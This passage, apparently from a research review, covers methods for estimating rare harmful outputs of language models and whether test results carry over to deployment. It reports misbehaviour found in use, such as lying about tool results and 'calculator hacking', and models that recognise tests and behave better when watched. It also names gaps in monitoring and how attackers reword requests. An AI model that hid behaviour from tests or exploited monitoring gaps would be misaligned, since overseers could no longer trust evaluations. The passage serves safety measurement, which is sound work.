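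Importance sampling matched these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to ordinary questions, and its advantage over direct sampling was larger for rarer behaviour.

The comparison covers only rates that brute force can measure. Those measurements are themselves imprecise, since ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues left out the questions for which brute force found no harm, so their smallest estimates, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on one question, were not checked directly.

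High estimates are easier to confirm than low ones. For each of 100 questions, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 100 answers to it from the target itself. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original questions. A low estimate might mean that the proposal missed the harmful answers the target gives.

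The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack, and any mistakes the automated judge makes carry over into the estimate.

### Sampling in stages

Some newer methods avoid a separate proposal model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the original model write many answers at once, pausing at intervals to shift more of the sampling to unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. To keep the estimate correct, the method divides each unfinished answer's weight among its continuations. If an unfinished answer that represents a thousandth of the probability has ten continuations, each represents a ten-thousandth.

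*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from physics, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps. If each of six steps succeeds one time in ten, the whole chain succeeds one time in a million, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each step's probability.

Both methods depend on a score that is high for openings likely to lead to harmful answers. If the worst answers begin just like refusals, the methods will mostly sample from other openings, and the estimate will usually be too low.

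In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) find rare outputs by repeatedly editing a text. They cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and keep or reject the result by a rule that favours the rare property. They then reweight the texts to remove the effect of the rule. They used this method to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes something very hard to read, such as a story in which a rhinoceros's name turns into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. With about as many generated tokens as four million direct samples, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could.

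Each text in this procedure depends on the one before, so the run has to be long enough to reach every kind of rare text. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by almost 100%. They concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude, which is itself a judgement. Readability is also easier to work with than harm, because a formula scores every text, so the sampler can move gradually towards the rare ones. For a harm that is either present or absent, the tester would have to devise a score that rises as a text gets closer to being harmful.

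### Predicting the risk of untested questions

A precise harm rate for one question is of limited use to a developer whose users will ask millions of others. To predict the risk of untested questions, Angell and colleagues estimated harm rates for 7,725 rewordings of their harmful questions and used 30% of them to predict the rest. If F is the share of questions with a harm rate at or below some threshold, then:

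chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds the threshold = 1 − Fⁿ

For example, if one question in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 500 new questions have a 39% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions matched the remaining 70% of rewordings well at several thresholds. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had wordings in both groups, which makes the result better evidence about new wordings than about new questions.

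The formula also can't predict a risk higher than any in the tested set. Above the highest observed harm rate, F is 1, so the predicted chance is zero however many new questions arrive. Predicting higher risks requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly questions become rarer as their risk rises.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such an assumption. They measure the "elicitation probability" of each test query, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then forecast how high this probability will get among a much larger number of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

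log(share of queries that score above ψ) = a · ψ + b

Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 gives the risk they expect from the worst of 100,000 queries.

Suppose that the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. An evaluator could therefore predict a serious weakness at larger scale from a test in which no query had more than a one in 10,000 chance of producing harm.

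Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A different model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Sampling many answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so the main experiments used a proxy, the probability that the tested model would give one specific harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

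The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the test queries, missed by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a minority were badly wrong, and there was no way to tell beforehand which those would be.

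Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The straight line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal curve's were too low 72% of the time. Larger tests helped the straight line in particular. Its average error in forecasting the worst of 10,000 queries fell from 2.15 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

A smaller experiment came closer to measuring harm itself by sampling repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those with a keyword that suggested harmful content. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. But the probabilities were much larger in this experiment, which left less room for an error of several orders of magnitude.

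### The shape of the tail

The straight line has some theoretical support. Under weak conditions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a curve from one family, the generalized Pareto distributions, whatever the rest of the data look like. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares this result to the central limit theorem. The curves differ in shape, which *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes with a single parameter. If it is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme values are relatively common. If it is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and if it is negative, the values have a maximum.

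The straight line that Jones and colleagues use corresponds to a shape parameter of zero. They justify it partly by analogy with how regularly a model's errors shrink during training, and partly because many, though not all, of the tails they measured looked straight. The choice of parameter strongly affects long forecasts. In the example above, the line predicted 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries. A curve through the same two starting points predicts 17% with a parameter of 0.2, and 0.2% with a parameter of −0.2. Ten scores are too few to decide between these, because the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.3 for a parameter estimated from ten values.

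*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) also points out that extreme value theory leaves the analyst to choose where the tail begins, and that it removes the risk of choosing a wrong model only in the limit, which real data can approach slowly. Jones and colleagues chose the ten highest scores as the tail. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a type that gets past the model's safeguards, a test of 1,000 queries will contain none of that type 98% of the time. In those cases, a line through the ten highest scores will carry no information about that type.

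Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, six or more orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Proven lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues also developed a method that makes no assumption about a proposal distribution or a tail. A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability, so its possible answers form a branching tree. The probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. A program can follow some of the branches, check the answers for harm and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The true harm rate can't be lower than this sum, because unexplored branches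 can only add to it.

For example, if the search finds three harmful answers with probabilities of 4, 1 and 0.5 in ten million, the harm rate for that prompt is at least 5.5 in ten million. This bound has no confidence level because it is a sum of known probabilities, with no sampling error. The program uses a rule of thumb to decide which branches to explore, and a poor rule makes the bound lower than it could be, but still correct.

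In tests on four harmful requests to two small models, most of the bounds fell between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶. Direct sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave upper bounds of about 4% to 28%. Judging by those upper bounds, the budget allowed only somewhere between 11 and 95 complete answers. A larger direct sample would have given much lower upper bounds but would still have been very unlikely to find harms this rare.

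A proven lower bound on the harm rate can show that a model is unsafe. If a developer has promised a harm rate below one in ten million on a certain prompt, a lower bound of 5.5 in ten million proves that the rate is higher than promised. The search also produces the harmful answers, which the developer can use to retrain the model.

A lower bound on the harm rate cannot show that a model is safe. If the bound is 10⁻³⁴, the true rate could be 10⁻³⁴ or 10%, because the search may have missed the branches containing most of the harmful probability. A search that finds no harmful answers gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of every model. To prove an upper bound in the same way, the program would have to find harmless answers and subtract their combined probability from 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens, there are about 10⁶⁴⁰ possible answers, and the harmless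 ones that a search could reach would usually account for too little of the probability to give a useful bound.

The proof also takes the harm labels as given. In three of the four tests, the program counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three terms, even if the rest was a warning. Like the Clopper-Pearson intervals, each bound applies only to one prompt at particular settings.

### Guarantees and judgements

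Importance sampling can also give a 95% lower bound on the true rate that is valid for any proposal. The estimate is never negative, and on average it does not exceed the true rate, even if the proposal misses some harmful answers. By Markov's inequality, it therefore has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate, so dividing it by 20 gives the bound. For Phi-4's riskiest rewording of the question about xenophobia, the estimate was 19%, so the lower bound is about 1%, or 0.04% after correcting for having picked the worst of 25 rewordings.

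There is no equally general guarantee in the other direction. An ordinary confidence interval computed from the spread of the weights can be misleading. In the example with answer C, 99.9% of samples contain no C, so both the estimate and its apparent margin of error are too small. Mixing in answers drawn directly from the target protects only down to the rate those answers could have detected by themselves.

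A claim that a harm rate is too low to count directly therefore depends on someone's judgement that the proposal covers the harmful answers, that a staged sampler has searched the right regions, or that the tail keeps its shape. Testers can gather evidence for these judgements by comparing estimates with brute force where the rates are high enough, repeating them with a different proposal, or forecasting data they have set aside, as Jones and colleagues did. If a check fails, they should discard the estimate. If it succeeds at one in 10,000, well-informed people may still disagree about whether the method works at one in a billion, and a confidence level computed from the sample can't settle that disagreement.

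## Whether test results carry over to real use

The bounds and estimates described so far apply only to the population of inputs that testers sampled. Users send a different mix of inputs, called the deployment distribution. A low harm rate on test inputs limits the harm rate in use only if behaviour on the tested inputs is informative about behaviour in deployment. This premise is called the linking assumption, and a 95% confidence level does not account for the chance that it is false.

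### A clean test of a harmful model

Kaur proves the point with a model that is harmful only on inputs that users send nearly all the time but the test almost never draws. The problem also arises in milder cases. Suppose a model answers harmfully whenever a user attaches a spreadsheet, and never otherwise. Three users in ten attach one, but only one test prompt in 100,000 includes one. A random sample of 520 test prompts will produce no harmful answers 99.5% of the time, and the tester will then report a 95% upper bound of 0.57%. That bound is correct for the test prompts, where the true rate is 0.001%, but the harm rate in use is 30%. Even a test of 10,000 prompts would produce no harmful answers 90% of the time.

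A linking assumption can be numerical. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in the test, the harm rate in use is at most w times the rate in the test. If w is 10, the bound of 0.57% in the test becomes 5.7% in use. In the spreadsheet example, w is 30,000, so the test gives no useful bound. Testers rarely know w, because the inputs that make it large are the ones they did not think to include.

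Kaur measured how similar prompts from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench are to 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. One similarity measure compared the words in the prompts, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. On two further measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real use, so Kaur concludes that combining them does not approximate real use.

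However, the real queries represent only ordinary use. The benchmarks consist of requests for harmful help, which ordinary users seldom make, so the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to check this. A model may also behave the same way despite a difference in wording, for example by refusing both versions of a request. The comparison is a reason to look for evidence for the linking assumption, but it doesn't prove that the assumption is false.

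### Replaying real conversations

A developer can make the linking assumption more plausible by testing a new model on what users recently asked the current one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. After software removes identifying details from conversations with the current model, the researchers randomly sample user messages from them. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, then have the new model write the next reply.

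An automated audit then searches the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each behaviour they track, the researchers write fixed instructions for an AI grader. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts, lying about the results of tools, and "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search.

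For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The table gives some of them, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
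|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. The other five were too low, and the worst, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far a developer can rely on the method in its current form.

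Across 60 forecasts for three models, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and a method can get a high correlation just by distinguishing the common ones from the rare ones.

A harder test is to compare the forecasts with those of simpler methods, the simplest of which assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. The researchers scored each method by how probable its forecasts made the observed counts. Replay scored better than this simplest method on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, so the study does not support the claim that replay is better overall.

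The other comparison was with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI uses in its system cards. The researchers fitted a line to the results of three earlier models to convert failures on these prompts into a rate in use. The forecasts registered before release beat this method on seven of the nine kinds of disallowed content it covers, but a lead that large would arise about 13% of the time if neither method were better. The April forecasts won on eight, and the corresponding figure was 0.6%. The researchers then found an error that had made the Challenging Prompts method look worse than it was. After the correction, replay won on six, and the figure was 4.7%. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say this result does not count as confirmation.

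Replay was more useful for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was a better predictor than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. Over three releases, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no failures from any model and so could not indicate a change. A developer most needs to know about large changes, but cannot restrict replay to them because it learns which rates changed only after release.

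A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation differs technically from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment, so that the messages matched those it received in real use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The change in users' messages therefore caused less error than the technical differences, but all of these models served the same product within eight months. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with substantially new abilities.

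The check after release also can't detect some grading errors, because it uses the same graders as the forecast. If they miss the same share of harmful replies both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to release their conversations in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts missed the actual rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

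Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Hiding this text from the grader raised the average error for behaviours such as deception from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the WildChat test to five models and 19 behaviours and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours related to agent-like work, such as misreporting what a tool did. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since only 5% of forecasts were off by more than a factor of 11. WildChat contains little agent-like work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

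Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had no rates from real use for other companies' models, so they compared their ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This may mean that models that fail more often in ordinary chats also fail more often when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the agreement is not evidence about serious ones. They acknowledge that their grader, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models.

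### What replay cannot cover

Replaying old conversations with a new model covers only what users already do. If the new model can handle tasks the old one couldn't, people will bring it those tasks, which the old conversations don't contain. Someone who stopped asking the old model about drug doses because it always refused may also start again after hearing that the new one answers.

Replay also tests only a single reply, at the end of a conversation that the old model helped to write. It doesn't show how the conversation would continue after the new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But those estimates were for ordinary chats, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

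Agents also read and change files, databases and websites. Rebuilding the exact state of these systems may be impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then tried to pick out the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the model imitating the tools had none of this information.

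That is good evidence of realism for coding sessions of this kind, but only as far as GPT-5.4 could judge. Even a convincing imitation of a tool does not test the real tool's effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, used mock versions of all tools that could change stored data. The test exposed failed tool calls before customers encountered them, but it could not cover delays, lasting changes to data or other side effects.

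Some behaviour is too rare to appear in the sample. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has a 90% chance of containing no example. Importance sampling and similar methods could allow replay to measure rarer failures, but only those that old conversations can trigger.

### Attackers are not a random sample

Replay measures how often a typical message leads to harm, while an attacker can keep trying until something works. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one harmful request in 10,000. A user who asks once has a 0.01% chance of getting one. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability:

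1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

An attacker who makes 30,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and software can make that many cheaply. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting attempts. If it closes each account after 100 failures, the chance of success per account is about 1%, so the attacker needs many accounts to have a good chance of succeeding.

Real attempts are not independent, so an average harm rate of one in 10,000 can describe very different risks. If every prompt works one time in 10,000, an attacker can repeat any of them until it works. If one prompt in 10,000 always works and the rest never do, repeating a single prompt will almost always fail, but an attacker who tries different prompts will eventually find the one that works and can then reuse or publish it. The harm rate among people who copy it will be 100%, even though the model has not changed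 since the test.

Attackers also search more efficiently than a random sampler. Kaur cites published attacks that put a forbidden request into the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. Angell and colleagues found that even rewording a question without any intent to deceive can greatly raise its harm rate. A bound estimated from ordinary traffic therefore does not limit an attacker's chance of success. Red-team campaigns are better suited to assessing this risk because they measure how much effort a determined person needs.

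### Models that recognise tests

Test results may also fail to carry over if the model can detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This could make the spreadsheet example realistic. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that do not look like tests, a test made of artificial prompts will contain almost none of the inputs that trigger the misbehaviour.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 12 models could recognise tests when asked, using records of 413 interactions from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older models in the study.

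Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify each interaction as a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Source of the interaction | Classified as a test when asked | States that it is an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
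|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The replayed conversations looked almost exactly like real use, while obvious features such as exam-style questions made the conventional tests recognisable. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own earlier conversations, whereas a new model would be continuing conversations written by an older one. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation affects how test-like it seems, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI does.

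Models mention being tested much less often than they can recognise it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5% of their reasoning texts in every condition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports rates near zero for most open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), even in scenarios designed to tempt agents into misconduct.

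A model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that could use a model's internal activations to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. It did so in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the scale Li and colleagues used. This doesn't prove that the difference affects the models' behaviour, since activations also reflect many features of a text that have no effect on the answer.

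### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested without changing the task. Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations linked to being tested. According to the system card, quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators, while results on other tests changed little. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When features associated with fake or suspicious content were suppressed, the model mentioned testing less and showed more misaligned behaviour.

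These results suggest that ordinary tests make the models look somewhat safer than they are. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring explanation for Opus 4.6, which is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, it would also check suspicious requests from real users in this way, and the test result would carry over.

Studies disagree about whether models behave differently when their written reasoning mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and AISI which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often, and that this inflates their measured safety. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition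 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning tests had little effect on behaviour.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared two kinds of remark about being tested in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it took the request as a test of its boundaries. They then inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, and 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. Awareness can therefore make a test's harm rate too high as well as too low. An average over both kinds of remark could show no effect because two large effects cancelled out.

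In the worst case, a model's ability to recognise tests greatly weakens a statistical bound. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test prompts and always behaves well when it does. Only about five of 520 prompts then carry any information about its behaviour in use, and five prompts without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Experiments so far do not suggest that recognition affects any current model this completely. But a tester who sees only a clean result cannot rule it out, and adding more prompts that the model recognises would not help.

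For this reason some evaluators no longer consider behavioural tests sufficient. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that testers looking for deception need access to a model's internals as well as its answers.

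### Monitoring after release

Monitoring samples real use, so it avoids artificial prompts and simulated tools. Its results still carry over only if future use resembles past use and the monitored conversations resemble the unmonitored ones.

Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and audited them for new kinds of misbehaviour, but found none. They conclude with 95% confidence that no new type occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, because a more common type would very probably appear at least ten times in a sample of this size. This assumes that there were at most ten new types and that the audit notices every type with ten or more examples. The evidence for the second assumption is thin. The audit did detect calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, but that was only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. At a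 rate just under 0.003%, a model that answers a million queries a day would still give nearly 30 harmful replies daily.

Monitoring also provides a record of forecasts and outcomes, which most safety claims lack. A developer that compares the two at every release can learn how large its errors usually are, at least for behaviours that happen often enough to be counted.

However, a measured rate can go out of date quickly. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product.

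The sample also excluded much real use: temporary chats, traffic from business customers and coding agents, conversations with attached files, conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and requests through the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. People planning serious misuse have reason to choose one of these channels, so a low rate in the monitored traffic is weak evidence about serious misuse. The graders also depend on the chain of thought to detect many kinds of deception, which they may miss if future models reason less openly.

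Monitoring detects a harm only after it has happened. This may be acceptable for a common, minor failure that the developer can correct within days, but it is too late for a catastrophe. Several weeks without a major incident, which reviewers sometimes cite as reassurance, are little evidence against an event that might happen once in ten years.

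## How expert judgement is elicited and how accurate it has been

Developers ask experts for their judgement about harms that are too rare to count and too serious to wait for. Experts can use evidence that a sample of outputs does not contain. An engineer may know that the training data included almost no conversations with attached spreadsheets, and so suspect a weakness that would not show up in a test of 520 prompts. A researcher who studies the model's internals may know what makes it refuse a request and how easily that mechanism breaks. Security staff know which safeguards surround the model, what attackers have tried recently and how earlier incidents began.

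Some questions in a safety argument concern how the developer would behave, rather than the model's outputs. Barrett and colleagues discuss a developer's claim that it would take its system offline within one day if its main safety claim became false. Judging whether it would do so requires forecasting whether executives would accept the cost.

Most expert judgement about the safety of AI models is informal. A team discusses the evidence in a meeting and agrees that the risk is "low". An outsider can't tell how many members had doubts, whether the most senior person spoke first, or what probability "low" stands for. Later events can't clearly prove the rating wrong because it has no stated probability.

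Structured elicitation follows a procedure fixed in advance. The organisers define each question precisely enough to have a factual answer, the experts record their own estimates, and a set rule combines them. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the aim of one such procedure as "rational consensus", in which everyone commits beforehand to the method for combining the experts' views, though the experts may still disagree.

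### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It runs in rounds:

1. A facilitator puts a precise question to a panel, such as whether anyone will publish a working way around a model's safeguards within six months of release.
2. Each expert privately gives a probability and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons, without names.
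4. The experts revise their estimates or keep them.
5. The rounds continue until the estimates settle or the panel reaches a set limit. The facilitator then takes the average or the median.

Suppose five experts first estimate a probability at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 40%. The expert at 40% explains that a similar trick worked on an earlier model, and in the next round the others raise their estimates to between 20% and 30%. The panel has used a fact that only one member knew. But if that expert had given no reason and dropped to 6% to fit in, the estimates would have converged even more, and the panel would have lost the information. Agreement after several rounds is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. The method also includes no check on whether the experts are good at estimating probabilities.

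### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke designed a procedure, the "classical model", that does include such a check. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already adopted experts' probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). Organisations have used the classical model for questions about nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

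Experts in a classical-model study answer the questions of interest, whose answers nobody knows. They also answer test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts do not. For one test question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

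For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert judges that there is a 5% chance the true value lies below the lowest number, a 50% chance it lies below the middle one, and a 5% chance it lies above the highest. The range from lowest to highest should therefore contain the true value 90% of the time.

Good test questions are hard to find. Hanea and Nane prefer questions that ask for predictions in the exact field of interest, and treat questions about past facts in a neighbouring field as a last resort. The questions should require judgement under uncertainty, not just memory. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten test questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least 15 for a study with up to 35 questions of interest.

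### Scoring calibration

The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. For M test questions, where s is the share of answers that fell into a bin and p is the expected share, the analyst calculates:

G = 2M · sum over the four bins of s · ln(s / p)

G is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

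Take an expert who answers ten test questions, with the true values falling 3, 3, 2 and 2 in the four bins.

| Where the true value fell | Expected number | Actual number | s · ln(s / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 2 | 0.277 |

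The last column adds up to 0.531, so G is 20 × 0.531 = 10.62, and the calibration score is about 0.014. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly only about 1.4% of the time. The expert was overconfident, since five of the ten true values fell outside the expert's ranges when only one should have.

The third decimal place means little here. Hanea and Nane warn that the chi-squared curve fits poorly with only ten questions, and counting every way ten answers can fall into the bins gives 0.0095 instead of 0.014. The best possible result on ten questions scores only 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in a bin.

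Hanea and Nane also describe two hypothetical experts who give the same ranges for ten questions and differ only in four middle estimates. One expert's four estimates are exactly right, but the rule for assigning ties to bins lowers that expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39. They conclude that the score can separate poor calibration (usually a score below 0.05) from acceptable calibration, but should not be used to rank experts who score above that level.

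The formula also assumes that the test questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that one unexpected development can push many answers into the same bin and give even a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. This could easily happen in a study of AI. If the ten questions all ask how one new model will do on various benchmarks, and the model is unusually strong, most of the answers will be above the experts' middle estimates. As with correlated prompts in a safety test, ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

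### From scores to weights

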